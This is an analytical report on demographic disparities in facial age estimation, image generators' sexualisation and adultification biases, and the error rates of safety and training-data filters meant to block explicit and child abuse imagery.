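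Biometric Update also reports that demographic disparities are falling among the newest algorithms, but its examples concern average error. The developer Innovatrics reduced its MAE to below 3.5 years for both East African men and women, and Cognitec reduced its MAE for East African women. In February 2026, ROC's new algorithm had the lowest MAE of any submission for South Asian women, at 2.5 years, according to Biometric Update's *ROC impresses in NIST biometric age estimation benchmark, Shufti makes debut*. Smaller errors usually mean fewer large overestimates, but not always, as the comparison of ROC and Unissey shows.

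In the May 2026 results, Entrust's Onfido algorithm wrongly turned away 6.0% of women and 12.8% of men, which suggests that a difference between the sexes remains. The algorithm may be more accurate for women, or it may guess higher ages for women than for men, which would also let more girls through. Comparing the pass rates for girls and boys would show which explanation is right.

*NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case* (Singal, 2026) reports that the rankings of algorithms change with demographics, image resolution and the age limit. The overall leader could therefore be a poor choice for an operator who wants to protect teenage girls who appear in small, blurred pictures.

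### The Australian trial

The Australian trial tested products from 13 companies on school students and "mystery shoppers", adults who tried the systems as customers would. It ran more than 27,000 tests on facial images, mostly of people aged 13 to 19. The students gave the trial a large sample of children close to the age limits, which few other tests have.

In the Age Assurance Technology Trial, six systems together passed 73% of fifteen-year-olds, 59% of fourteen-year-olds and 38% of thirteen-year-olds when the limit was 16 with no buffer. The trial left out two other systems that performed badly at this limit. If errors were spread evenly around the true age, fewer than half of the fifteen-year-olds should have passed, so the six systems were overestimating. RNZ's *Six months out from social media ban* (2025) cites an ABC News report that the tests repeatedly placed children as young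 as 15 in their twenties and thirties.

For skin tone, the trial sorted people into three pairs of Fitzpatrick types and compared each pair's MAE with the average of the three.

| Skin type | MAE | Ratio to average |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 (lightest) | 2.55 years | 0.94 |
| 3–4 | 2.60 years | 0.96 |
| 5–6 (darkest) | 3.01 years | 1.11 |

The two lighter groups had roughly 10,000 tests each and the darkest group about 2,250. The exact counts differ between the trial's chart and the written description of it, but the errors are the same in both. The trial applied the four-fifths rule, an American test for discrimination in hiring, to the result and accepted any ratio between 0.80 and 1.25. It found no significant evidence of systemic disparity by that standard.

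This is a weak test of equal protection, because ratios of average error can look acceptable when pass rates differ greatly. In Dermalog's 2024 results for people aged 14 to 17, the MAE was 4.7 years for girls and 3.6 for boys, which gives ratios of 1.13 and 0.87. Both ratios would satisfy the trial's rule, and the girls' ratio is almost the same as that of the darkest-skinned group in Australia. But the algorithm estimated that 11.2% of the girls were 25 or older, compared with 5.1% of the boys.

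The trial's review of the companies' documents noted more false positives, meaning more underage people let through, among users with darker skin, but gave no rates. It suggested that future work examine false positives by skin tone and age limit. The trial showed that average errors are moderately larger for the darkest skin types, but not how much more often darker-skinned children pass as older.

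There is even less evidence for Indigenous Australians. The Age Assurance Technology Trial's main report, *Part A*, states that there was "no substantial difference" in outcomes for First Nations and Torres Strait Islander people. The volume on age estimation reports no consistent or statistically significant evidence of worse performance, but adds that the samples were too small and that more testing is needed. The trial could easily have missed a real gap with such small samples, so the main report's claim is stronger than its evidence. Several companies also acknowledged that they had too few Indigenous faces in their training data.

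Biometric Update's *Age assurance trial's statement on bias called into question in data analysis* reports that the Guardian analysed the trial's data and, contrary to the trial's conclusion, found the software less accurate for people with an Indigenous or south-east Asian background. Young people from these groups were more likely to pass as over the age limit, and older people were more likely to be taken for minors. The small samples limit the Guardian's finding about Indigenous people as much as the trial's, but they are a reason to do more testing rather than to assume that the groups are equally protected.

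A separate study in the journal *Big Data & Society* tested one widely used facial age estimator. Writing for the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre on automated decision-making, the researchers called such tools unreliable and reported racial and gender bias. The bias matches the broad pattern in NIST's results, though a test of one tool can't show how large the gaps are in others.

### Children in ordinary photographs

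Everyone in the tests above faced a camera for an official or a check. People in ordinary photographs may look away, stand in the background or appear only in part. Kireev, Creţu and colleagues (2025) built a test for such pictures in *A Manually Annotated Image-Caption Dataset for Detecting Children in the Wild*. They labelled 10,000 captioned pictures by hand as showing a child or not, including pictures of fictional children and partly visible bodies.

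The researchers tried three detectors on it, one of them a commercial age estimation system. The best found 75.3% of the pictures with children. The pictures pose many of the difficulties a filter faces on a platform, so this test is a better guide to a filter's likely performance than one on passport-style portraits. But the 75.3% combines all the children, so it doesn't show whether the detector missed some groups more than others. Labels for perceived sex, skin tone and age band would make that comparison possible.

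NIST's results show that protection can fall sharply when image quality drops. On office portraits, Incode's 2024 algorithm judged 3.3% of girls and 0.6% of boys aged 14 to 17 to be 25 or older. On webcam photographs from the border, the rates were 17.7% and 6.5%. The gap between girls and boys grew from 2.7 to 11.2 percentage points, although the ratio of the two rates fell. Three other algorithms also passed more minors on the border photographs, while Unissey's and Neurotechnology's passed fewer. Image quality can therefore change both the size of a gap and which product works best.

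Small faces are another difficulty. NIST now reports error by the number of pixels between the pupils, according to Biometric Update's *Latest NIST FATE sees two new algorithms, fresh focus on interocular distance*. These error figures come from police photographs of adults, so they can help an operator decide when a face is too small to judge, but they can't show how that limit differs for children. The border photographs average 38 pixels between the eyes, and a face in the background of a picture may have far fewer.

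Abusive images differ even more from the portraits. The child may be partly clothed or lying down, and some images, like those in the Brazilian police collection, show no face. A low pass rate on immigration portraits therefore does not guarantee a low miss rate on abuse images, where a gap measured on portraits could widen, narrow or reverse.

Age estimates are also hard to test on generated images, because the people in them have no true age. Annotators' guesses can hide adultification, as they can in the police labels. The age requested in the prompt is also unreliable, because some generators draw certain children as older than requested.

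## Experiments on image generators and their filters

An output filter can only examine the pictures a generator produces. If the generator draws girls from one group as older than requested, or gives women less clothing than men, the filter has a different task for each group even before it makes any errors. Most experiments on this question measure only the generator, but two from 2023 also tested a safety filter on the pictures.

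### Girls drawn as older than requested

Castleman and Korolova (2025), in *Adultification Bias in LLMs and Text-to-Image Models*, tested whether image generators show a bias similar to one found in psychological research, in which adults judged Black children to be older and less innocent than white children. They used Meta's image generator, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, FLUX.1-dev and Playground v2.5. Each prompt asked for a Black or white girl aged 10, 14 or 18 in a dress and described her looks with one of three adjectives. They made 20 pictures for every combination, or 360 per generator.

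Automated scoring was unreliable, so the researchers recruited 192 people in the United States, balanced by race and gender, to rate the pictures. For each picture, six of them guessed the girl's age in years and scored how revealing her outfit was from 1 to 5. The table gives the average for Black girls minus the average for white girls. An asterisk marks differences statistically significant at the 5% level.

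| Generator | Perceived age, asked for 10 | Asked for 14 | Asked for 18 | Revealing outfit, asked for 10 | Asked for 14 | Asked for 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | +0.4 | +1.2* | +2.2* | +0.27* | +0.20 | +0.21 |
| Playground | +0.2 | +0.8 | +3.5* | +0.51* | +0.71* | +0.77* |
| Stable Diffusion | −1.2* | −0.5 | +2.5* | +0.04 | +0.08 | +0.12 |
| FLUX | −0.4 | −2.7 | −0.5 | +0.17 | −0.16 | +0.07 |

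Meta's generator and Playground fit the pattern of adultification. Stable Diffusion drew Black girls as younger than white girls when prompted for ten-year-olds and as older when prompted for eighteen-year-olds, with no real difference in clothing. FLUX showed no significant differences. The paper's abstract attributes the bias to image generators in general, which is a broader claim than these results support.

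The largest age gaps are in the prompts for 18-year-olds, who are adults. The prompts for 14-year-olds matter more for child protection, and in those only Meta's generator made Black girls look significantly older.

Some of the gap may come from the raters, who may themselves see Black girls as older. Castleman and Korolova acknowledge this and point to the high agreement between raters, but raters can agree because they share a bias. Testing the same raters on photographs of real girls of known age would show how much of the gap comes from their bias.

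### What an age check would do with these pictures

Castleman and Korolova did not run an age estimator on the pictures, so its likely effect has to be inferred. In a hypothetical case, the white girls a generator draws look 15 on average and the Black girls look 16.2, which is the gap for Meta's generator at 14. An unbiased age estimator then judges the pictures. Its estimates are normally distributed around the apparent age, with a standard deviation of four years.

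| Age limit | White girls judged to be over the limit | Black girls judged to be over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 22.7% | 32.6% |
| 25 | 0.6% | 1.4% |

Even an unbiased age estimator would therefore mistake more of the Black girls for adults. An estimator that overestimated Black girls' ages, as several products did for girls born in West Africa in NIST's tests, would mistake even more of them. The effect would be reversed for the ten-year-olds in Stable Diffusion's pictures, because the Black girls looked younger.

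An evaluator who judges such a picture by appearance would call a figure who looks 20 an adult and record no error, while one who goes by the prompt would record a miss. In an edited photograph of a real girl, her actual age determines whether she counts as a child. An edit that made her look older could cause the age check to miss her, but the experiment used only invented girls, so it can't show whether generators make such edits.

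Checking the prompt avoids part of the problem, since a filter can find a stated age there however the generator draws the girl. But a platform that receives the picture later without the prompt can't run this check. A lawful age in the prompt also doesn't guarantee that the picture shows an adult. With one generator and one of the adjectives, the supposed eighteen-year-olds looked 15.9 years old on average. A system that checks only the prompt would let those pictures through, so it needs to check the picture as well.

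Castleman and Korolova also tested whether Meta's generator refuses requests equally often for girls of different races. They sent each prompt at least 15 times, using only the most sexualised adjective because the generator had refused no prompts with the others. It refused fewer requests for Black girls than for white or Asian girls, but the differences were not statistically significant. With 15 attempts per group, the test could detect only very large gaps. If the generator had refused all 15 requests for a white girl, it would have had to accept at least five of the 15 for a Black girl for the difference to be significant. Refusals also depended heavily on how the prompt expressed the girl's age, so a result for one wording may not hold for another.

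### Who is sexualised without a request for it

The pictures of women that reach a filter may also be more revealing than those of men when the prompt doesn't mention clothing. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* studied 13,200 pictures from each of two generators, Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3.5 Medium. The prompts asked for a front photo of an Asian, Black or white woman or man, and some included one of ten descriptions, such as "happy" or "untrustworthy". Both generators showed women with bare necks, shoulders and cleavage more often than men, whatever the description. An NSFW classifier also flagged the pictures of women more often.

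The newer version did not improve this. It also generated people who looked younger, according to age-estimation software, which would put more adults near an age filter's cutoff.

One possible cause is how developers tune generators towards pictures people like. They often use a reward model, which scores the quality of a picture and is usually trained on people's choices between pictures. *Bias at the End of the Score* examined the effects of optimising for a high score. The image generator starts from random noise, and the researchers adjusted this noise step by step to raise the score, without changing the generator. The prompts described ordinary scenes, such as a Black woman holding a phone.

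The reward model PickScore had the strongest effect. With it, the share of pictures that an NSFW classifier flagged rose by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men, averaged over three generators. In some cases clothed women ended up in underwear or nude. PickScore learned from the choices of anonymous users of a web app, so their tastes may be part of the reason. Two other reward models produced a similar gap between women and men with one of the generators.

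Reward models can also change which groups appear in pictures. A second experiment started with pictures of people from different groups and used prompts that mentioned neither race nor gender. Two reward models, HPS and ImageReward, turned more than 80% of the Black people into people software classified as white. If developers tuned a generator this way, its filter would receive fewer pictures of Black people, and its errors on them would be harder to notice.

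Image generators can also comply with requests for nudity more fully for one group than for another. Schneider and Hagendorff (2024), in *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, tested ten popular versions of Stable Diffusion. They made 24,000 pictures, including 6,000 from prompts for nude men, nude women or sexual acts. A commercial classifier from Hive flagged 69.4% of the pictures from prompts for nude women and 30.6% of those for nude men. The generators often cropped men at the waist. They left out the genitals in 54% of the pictures of men, and covered or left them out in 18% of the pictures of women.

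If the number of requests and the miss rate were the same for pictures of women and of men, a filter would therefore let through more than twice as many explicit pictures of women as of men.

None of these prompts mentioned race. White people appeared in 41.1% of the nude and sexual pictures and Black people in 7.9%. At that rate, the 6,000 pictures would include only about 480 of Black people, or 48 per generator, which is too few to measure a miss rate precisely. Researchers who generate their own test pictures therefore need to specify the groups they want to compare. The lower percentage doesn't mean Black people are safer from abuse, because a user can name a race or upload a photograph.

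### Using an NSFW classifier to measure sexualisation

Several of these results rely on an NSFW classifier to decide which pictures are sexualised, which is circular if the classifier itself scores pictures of women too high. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* acknowledges that its detector may do this.

*Bias at the End of the Score* compares pictures before and after a change, which removes only part of the problem. In an invented example, tuning a generator makes its pictures of women and men more explicit by the same amount. The classifier adds half a point to the score of every picture of a woman and flags scores above 2, and scores have a standard deviation of 1.

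| | Average score before | Average score after | Flagged before | Flagged after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 0 | 1 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 13.6 points |
| Women | 0.5 | 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% | 24.2 points |

The increase for women is almost twice as large, although the pictures changed equally. The women's scores started closer to the threshold, so the same rise pushed more of them over it.

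A measure of bare skin doesn't have this weakness. *Bias at the End of the Score* used software to divide each person into skin, clothing and hair, then calculated body skin as a share of the whole visible person. PickScore raised this share 2.3 times as much for women as for men, close to the ratio of 2.7 for the NSFW classifier, so the classifier's bias is unlikely to explain the whole gap. However, bare skin is only a rough guide to sexualisation, because an image of a swimmer shows a lot of it and a sexual pose may show little.

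People can judge pose and context, although they have their own biases. For *Erasing 'Ugly' from the Internet*, 60 young women and non-binary people in Britain who used social media rated 1,200 pictures. Three raters scored each picture from 1 (safe for work) to 6 (not safe for work). The pictures came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and F-Lite, a generator whose developers say they trained it only on safe images. The prompts asked for a man, woman or non-binary person with a flattering, unflattering or neutral feature, such as lush lips or a hooked nose.

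About 22% of the ratings fell in the upper half of the scale, with no significant difference between the generators. Men were sometimes sexualised more than women. Pictures of men scored higher than pictures of women with neutral descriptions, by 0.62 points when the men's descriptions were flattering and by 0.49 points when they were unflattering. Unflattering descriptions raised the scores for women by 0.47 points compared with neutral ones. Non-binary people with unflattering descriptions also had relatively high scores, and raters thought they looked younger than the women.

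These ratings weaken the idea that generators sexualise women more than men whatever the prompt. They don't refute the studies that used classifiers, because those studies used different prompts and pictures. Agreement between the raters was moderate, at 0.57 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. A stronger study would collect human ratings and classifier scores for the same pictures. If people rated the pictures of women and men as equally sexualised but the classifier flagged more of the women, that would be direct evidence of bias in the classifier.

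Software that sorts people into groups can cause a similar problem. *Aesthetics as Structural Harm* tested three programs that guess gender from a face. On pictures that Stable Diffusion 3.5 made without any added description, one of them, DeepFace, recognised 93.5% of the white women as women but only 58.5% of the Black women. It recognised all the men as men. An audit that used DeepFace to label gender would count about four in ten Black women in these pictures as men, and any false alarms on their pictures would count toward the men's false-alarm rate instead of the women's.

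Schneider and Hagendorff used DeepFace to label race. Its errors on gender are a reason to check a sample of the labels by hand, though they don't show how well it recognises race. When the prompt names the group, researchers can use the prompt as the label if the generator follows it.

### Filters tested on generated people

In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, Garcia, Hirota and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion 1.4 to generate one picture from each of 4,614 captions in Google Conceptual Captions. The generator's safety filter flagged 36 pictures, or 0.8%. To compare groups, the researchers used labels for the people in the original photographs, so a picture counted as one of women if its caption came from a photograph of women.

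Gender was the only attribute that stood out to the researchers. Women accounted for 35.0% of the original photographs but 51.6% of the flags, while men accounted for 42.3% of the photographs and 35.5% of the flags.

The evidence is thin because the filter flagged so few pictures. The percentages account for 31 of the 36 flagged pictures: 16 of women, 11 of men and four from photographs that showed both. By those counts, the filter flagged 0.99% of the pictures of women and 0.56% of the pictures of men, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The other five pictures could change the result, since the filter would have flagged 16 pictures of each sex if all five were of men, while chance would be an unlikely explanation if all five were of women. The counts for other groups are even smaller, with five flags for children and one for darker-skinned people.

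Garcia and colleagues point out that even a clear gap could arise because the filter is more likely to flag women or because the generator draws more revealing pictures from captions about women. Leu and colleagues tested the filter from the next version of Stable Diffusion on real photographs from the same collection and found only a small gap between women and men. This makes it more plausible that the generator contributed.

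In a larger test, reported in *Safety and Fairness for Content Moderation in Generative Models* (2023), Hao, Kumar and colleagues at Google made 40,904 pictures from 10,226 prompts, about half of which they had designed to provoke harmful output. The generator's developers had removed most explicit and violent images from its training data. A classifier scored each picture for explicitness, and the filter blocked the top 5%. That put the threshold at only about 0.09 out of 1, so many blocked pictures may have been harmless. Software labelled the people in the pictures as feminine or masculine in appearance.

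| Prompts | Feminine, blocked | Masculine, blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No gender mentioned | 4.8% | 3.1% |
| Gender mentioned | 3.6% | 3.7% |
| Matched pairs, such as a female and a male doctor in an office | 1.2% | 2.4% |

The filter blocked women more often only when the prompt left gender open. For sexually explicit prompts of this kind, the generator drew mostly women. Part of the gap may therefore arise because more of the explicit pictures showed women. The matched pairs are a better comparison because only the requested gender differs. In those pairs, the filter blocked men at twice the rate of women. Hao and colleagues describe the result as parity within one percentage point, although the gap in the matched pairs is 1.2 points.

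The experiment relied on the classifier's scores to decide which pictures were explicit, so none of these figures is a false-alarm rate or a miss rate. Calculating either would require someone to judge which pictures were really explicit.

Both studies are early, so their percentages are a poor guide to current products. Later experiments suggest that the underlying issue persists in generators. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still showed more bare skin on women than on men, and tuning for human preferences widened a similar gap in other generators. How a current filter treats those pictures depends on its training and threshold.

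### Equal treatment as a second constraint

Developers usually give a filter the single task of blocking every picture above a certain level of explicitness. Hao and colleagues propose adding a second task, "minimizing the discrepancy in treatment of different social identities", because of the gap they found for prompts without a stated gender. They did not build or test a filter that does this.

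The two constraints can conflict. If the filter must block everything above a given score, the second constraint can have an effect only if developers retrain the classifier or move the threshold. Hao and colleagues favour correcting the classifier with existing methods for making classifiers treat groups equally.

Which difference the developers try to reduce also matters. Hao and colleagues compared the share of all pictures that the filter blocked. If 40 of 1,000 pictures of women and 10 of 1,000 pictures of men were explicit, a perfect filter would block 4% of the pictures of women and 1% of the pictures of men. To make the shares equal, it would have to block 30 harmless pictures of men or release 30 explicit pictures of women. The second option would make the filter look fairer while protecting women less.

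Applying the second constraint to error rates avoids this. The perfect filter in the example has a miss rate of zero for both groups, so it needs no correction. For a real filter, developers could require the miss rate to stay below a set limit for every group and choose the version with the fewest false alarms. They would need explicit test pictures of each group with labels checked by people, because a second classifier could make the same mistakes as the first.

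## Filters on training data

The filters in these experiments check finished pictures, so a false alarm blocks one picture for one user. When a classifier filters training data instead, its errors have longer-lasting effects because they change what the generator learns. If the filter wrongly flags many pictures of one group, the generator has fewer examples of that group and may draw it less often for all users. If the filter misses an explicit image, the image stays in the training data and the generator can learn from it.

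Even a filter with equal error rates can affect groups unequally. Suppose a collection contains 100,000 pictures of women, 5% of them explicit, and 100,000 pictures of men, 1% of them explicit. For both groups, the filter misses 2% of the explicit pictures and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones. Removing every flagged picture would delete 9,650 pictures of women and 5,930 of men, and would leave 100 explicit pictures of women and 20 of men in the collection.

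| | Explicit pictures removed | Harmless pictures removed | Share of all pictures lost | Explicit pictures left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 4,900 | 4,750 | 9.7% | 100 |
| Men | 980 | 4,950 | 5.9% | 20 |

The filter removes more of the women's pictures than the men's, and the generator still has five times as many explicit pictures of women as of men to learn from. A higher false-alarm rate for women removes even more of their pictures. Filtering Google Conceptual Captions (GCC) with the CLIP-classifier that Leu and colleagues audited would have reduced women's share of the single-sex photographs in their sample from 36% to 32%.

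### How filtering DALL·E 2's data removed women

OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes such a loss in a commercial generator. To remove violent and sexual images from hundreds of millions of captioned pictures, OpenAI first trained classifiers on a few hundred examples of what to remove and what to keep, then had people label more images. Some of these were images the classifier had flagged, most of them harmless, and training on them reduced false alarms. To reduce misses, OpenAI trained hundreds of versions of the classifier on different parts of the labelled data, noted which harmful images they tended to miss, and searched the full collection for similar ones.

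That search works best for harmful images that resemble the labellers' existing examples. If those examples had included hardly any explicit pictures of darker-skinned people, the search would have been poor at finding more.

OpenAI set the filter thresholds to catch nearly every image that broke its content policy, because adding knowledge to a model later is easier than removing it. The filters removed about 5% of the training images, and most of the removed images did not break the policy.

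To see what the filters had done, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier generator, with the same settings, one on the filtered collection and one on the unfiltered collection. The filtered copy produced less explicit content, as intended, but it also drew fewer women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered copy drew more men than women, and the filtered copy drew almost exclusively men.

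OpenAI then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had cut the frequency of "woman" by 14% and of "man" by 6%. The company suggested that the collection may have shown women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may have been biased, but the caption counts can't distinguish between these two causes.

The change in word counts is also much smaller than the change in the pictures of chief executives. If "woman" and "man" had been equally common before filtering, "woman" would still have made up 48% of their combined uses afterwards. The filters may have removed more women from some settings than from others, or training may have exaggerated the imbalance. OpenAI does not say how many pictures of chief executives it compared.

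### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI corrected the imbalance by giving some of the images left after filtering more weight in training. In its example, a filter removes half of the cat images and three quarters of the dog images from a collection that had equal numbers of each, which leaves two cat images for every dog image. Counting each remaining dog image twice restores the balance.

To avoid listing the affected categories by hand, OpenAI trained another classifier to guess whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered collection. Each image's weight is the ratio of the two probabilities:

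weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

An image with an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection gets a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4. OpenAI kept this classifier simple so that it would pick up broad categories of image rather than relearn exactly what the filter removes. With the weights applied, one of the two words was about 1% rarer than in the unfiltered collection and the other about 1% more common. The generator's pictures also became much more similar to those from the copy trained on unfiltered data.

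Reweighting can't restore variety. If only a few pictures of women in some setting survive the filter, the generator learns more intensively from those same few. Reweighting might also increase the influence of explicit pictures of women that the filter missed. These resemble the pictures it removed, so the second classifier may well give them high weights, which counting caption words would not reveal.

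OpenAI loosened the filters for DALL·E 3. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, this enlarged the training dataset and reduced the bias against generating women. It presumably also left more sexual images in the data, so later checks have more to block.

### Who a quality filter leaves out

Quality filters can also remove some demographic groups at higher rates than others. *Who's in and who's out* (Hong, Kohno and colleagues, 2024) audited a common method that keeps a picture only if its CLIP embedding is close enough to that of its caption. The researchers applied it to 12.8 million of the 12.8 billion captioned pictures in CommonPool, part of the DataComp research benchmark, and kept the 30% with the closest matches, as is usual for this method.

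Captions with words such as "lesbian", "gay" and "transgender" were much less likely to pass the filter than captions that mentioned other identities. To compare people in the pictures, Hong and colleagues ran Amazon's face software on 100,000 images and used the roughly 11,000 with exactly one detected face. Faces labelled male outnumbered faces labelled female by 42.1% before filtering and 63.9% afterwards, so the female share fell from 41% to 38%. They call this "exclusion amplification" because the filter removed a larger proportion of a group that was already underrepresented.

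Among people over 20, pictures of women generally passed the filter less often than pictures of men, but among younger people, pictures of women and girls passed more often. Removal rates by race didn't follow the pattern of exclusion amplification. The filter removed pictures of Asian people most often, followed by pictures of white, Latino and Black people, even though white people made up two thirds of the pictures. Within the Black group, 35% of pictures of men passed, compared with 29% of pictures of women.

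Software inferred all these labels, and CLIP supplied the ones for race, so the race labels partly reflect how CLIP groups faces. The filter also favoured English captions and Western websites, so some of the gaps between groups may come from differences in language or in how carefully websites describe their pictures. Whatever the cause, a generator trained on the filtered data has fewer pictures of the excluded groups to learn from.

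The audit did not measure how CommonPool's NSFW filters treated different groups, because the filters had already run. Among about 400,000 samples, it found 211 with sexually explicit captions that the filters had missed, and 11 of these also passed the quality filter. Five of the explicit captions used words such as "teen" or "schoolgirl", and the researchers chose not to look at the pictures. They estimate that 6.3 to 7.2 million samples in the whole collection have explicit captions and that 250,000 to 450,000 of those would pass the quality filter, though the second range is too narrow for an estimate based on 11 examples.

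Hong and colleagues recount that in 2023 the researcher David Thiel found thousands of CSAM images in LAION-5B. LAION's NSFW classifier had failed to tag some of them.

Images of adults that filters miss may help explain why generators trained on filtered data still produce nudity. *Safe and Reliable Diffusion Models via Subspace Projection* (2025) used NudeNet to count exposed body parts in generated pictures. It found 376 in pictures from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 197 in pictures from version 2.1, which developers had retrained on filtered data. The two versions differ in other ways, so filtering may not account for the whole drop.

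### Removing children from training data

A generator trained without known abuse images can still produce CSAM, because it can combine what it has learned from ordinary pictures of children with what it has learned from adult pornography. Thorn and the nonprofit All Tech Is Human therefore recommend removing images of children from any training collection that contains adult sexual content. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (Creţu, Kireev and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this works.

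The study first compared more than 20 ways of finding children in captioned pictures. Some estimated age from faces or bodies, some asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question, and others searched the captions. The test pictures came from GCC and LAION-Face, a collection of web pictures with faces. For each type of detector, the table shows the one that found the most children.

| Detector uses | Children found, GCC | False alarms, GCC | Children found, LAION-Face | False alarms, LAION-Face |
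|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Picture | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

The best detector missed about one in sixteen pictures with children and flagged more than a third of the pictures without them. Many false alarms came from its list of 556 English words and phrases, which it searched for in captions, even inside other words. For example, it flagged a picture with "celebration" in its caption because the word contains "brat". On LAION-Face, four of the face-based estimators found only 59% to 76% of the pictures with children.

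A filter with a small miss rate can still leave many pictures in a large collection. The researchers' chosen filter left about 9,800 pictures of children in GCC and about 519,000 in LAION-Face.

Creţu and colleagues then trained image generators from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of both collections. They used a child wearing glasses as a harmless substitute for CSAM and had more than 1,100 people judge the pictures. Filtering made such pictures harder to produce but did not prevent them. The researchers conclude that filtering offers limited protection when a company keeps control of its model and none when anyone can download and modify it. The results may not carry over exactly to abuse imagery because the test pictures showed faces and clothed bodies.

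The children's average apparent age also rose from about 7.5 to about 15. With an age limit of 18, the unbiased age estimator from the adultification example would mistake a child who looks 7.5 for an adult 0.4% of the time and one who looks 15 about 23% of the time. Filtering the training data could therefore make some of the remaining pictures harder for an output filter to catch.

Creţu and colleagues give no miss rates by sex or skin tone, so it is unknown whether the detectors missed some children more often than others. Age estimators make unequal errors on portraits, which is a reason to suspect that they did. If a filter missed 4% of the pictures of lighter-skinned children and 12% of those of darker-skinned children, three times as large a share of the pictures of darker-skinned children would remain in the training data, and the generator might be better able to depict the children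 the filter had protected least.

The GCC test set is large enough to detect a gap of that size. It contains 1,675 pictures of children, and the best detector missed about 100 of them. If 200 of the pictures showed darker-skinned children and the detector missed 12 of those, its true miss rate for that group would probably be between 3% and 10%.

False alarms may have affected adults unequally too. The word list includes "girl", "babe", "young woman", "lad" and "young man", but the study does not report whether the filter removed more women or more men. Filtering made mothers in the generated images look about 9 to 12 years older, probably because pictures of young mothers often include their children. The researchers also noticed more mothers with head coverings but did not count them. With a filter that had fewer false alarms, the age change disappeared for LAION-Face but not for GCC.

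### Erasing explicit content after training

Developers can also try to remove a concept from a trained generator by altering the model, which takes much less computation than training a new one. Wei, Li and Marculescu (2024) found in *Fairness Implications of Machine Unlearning* that some methods for erasing explicit content amplify a generator's biases. To counter this, they searched for a mix of training images that balanced safety and fairness.

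A larger comparison gives mixed results. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025), in *EMMA*, tested five erasure methods on versions of Stable Diffusion. They generated pictures from prompts that mentioned "a person" and measured whether these looked more like the pictures for "a man" or for "a woman":

gender bias = average (similarity to the man's picture − similarity to the woman's picture)

A positive score means the generator's default person looks more like a man. The ethnicity scores compare white people with Black and Asian people in the same way. The table shows the scores before and after erasing unsafe content, which includes violence and hate as well as sex.

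| Method | Gender | White compared with Black | White compared with Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| CA | 0.005 → 0.011 | 0.031 → 0.032 | 0.021 → 0.026 |
| ESD | 0.005 → 0.007 | 0.031 → 0.024 | 0.021 → 0.021 |
| UCE | 0.005 → 0.006 | 0.031 → 0.029 | 0.021 → 0.035 |
| MACE | 0.005 → 0.008 | 0.031 → 0.035 | 0.021 → 0.022 |
| FMN | 0.009 → −0.002 | 0.052 → 0.034 | 0.067 → 0.037 |

Four methods raised the gender score slightly, while some ethnicity scores rose and others fell. The paper's text describes ESD as consistently amplifying both gender and ethnic bias, but in the paper's table, ESD's ethnicity scores fell or stayed the same. The changes are small and reported without margins of error, and similarity scores don't measure how many women or Black people the generator would draw.

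Before any concepts were erased, Stable Diffusion 2.1, which was trained on filtered data, was more biased than version 1.4 on all three measures. FMN's scores start higher because it was applied to version 2.1, while the other methods were applied to 1.4. Filtering could be one reason for the greater bias, though the two versions also use different text encoders, the part of the model that interprets the prompt.

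Erasure can also remove too much. *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) found that SalUn, a method that learns the concept of nudity from unsafe images, associated nudity with the whole human body and suppressed ordinary body features. If most of those images showed women, SalUn could degrade ordinary pictures of women more than those of men.

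The protection can also be unequal. *Reliable and Efficient Concept Erasure of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) reports that its own method and nearly all the others it tested removed female nudity more completely than male nudity. Stable Diffusion draws mostly female bodies when prompted with "nudity", so erasing what that word produces leaves much of the male nudity in place. A developer could correct this by erasing male and female nudity separately, and check the result by counting what remains of each.

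## What developers disclose and what is seen in use

Anyone can inspect the inner workings of an open image generator such as Stable Diffusion, but an outsider who tests a commercial one usually sees only a picture or a refusal. Only the company knows what its filters blocked. The public depends on companies' own safety documents for error rates and must look for evidence of harm in counts of images that have already spread.

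### What the documents for image generators report

OpenAI publishes system cards, which describe a product's risks, safeguards and safety tests. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) gives error rates for a classifier that sorts uploaded pictures into photorealistic children, photorealistic adults and everything else. At launch, OpenAI did not allow users to edit pictures of photorealistic children, so if the classifier missed a child, someone could alter a real child's photograph unless another check stopped them.

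On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, the classifier recognised 97% of the 1,113 photorealistic children. OpenAI had tuned it to answer "child" in doubtful cases, and it labelled only 77.6% of the 919 adults correctly. OpenAI does not split these results by sex or skin tone, so the classifier could miss children in some groups much more often than in others.

The addendum reports the gender, race and skin tone of the people the generator draws. When prompts for a single person did not specify these traits, 79% of the people were male and 67% were white, compared with 86% and 90% for the older DALL·E 3. The share of Black people rose from 0% to 19%. OpenAI therefore had a way to label pictures by group, but the published breakdown covers the people in the generated pictures, not the classifier's mistakes. The figures are still useful for planning a test, because a filter tested only on DALL·E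 3's pictures of individuals would have been tested on almost no images of Black people.

Google's tests of Imagen 3, a 2024 image generator, had a similar gap. Google compared the model's overall rate of policy violations with Imagen 2's, and separately classified the people in its pictures by perceived age, gender and skin tone. In pictures of 140 professions, 86% of the feminine-looking people appeared to be under 35, compared with 60% of the masculine-looking ones. An age check would therefore be applied to women who look younger, on the whole, than the men, but these figures can't show how often it would mistake either for minors.

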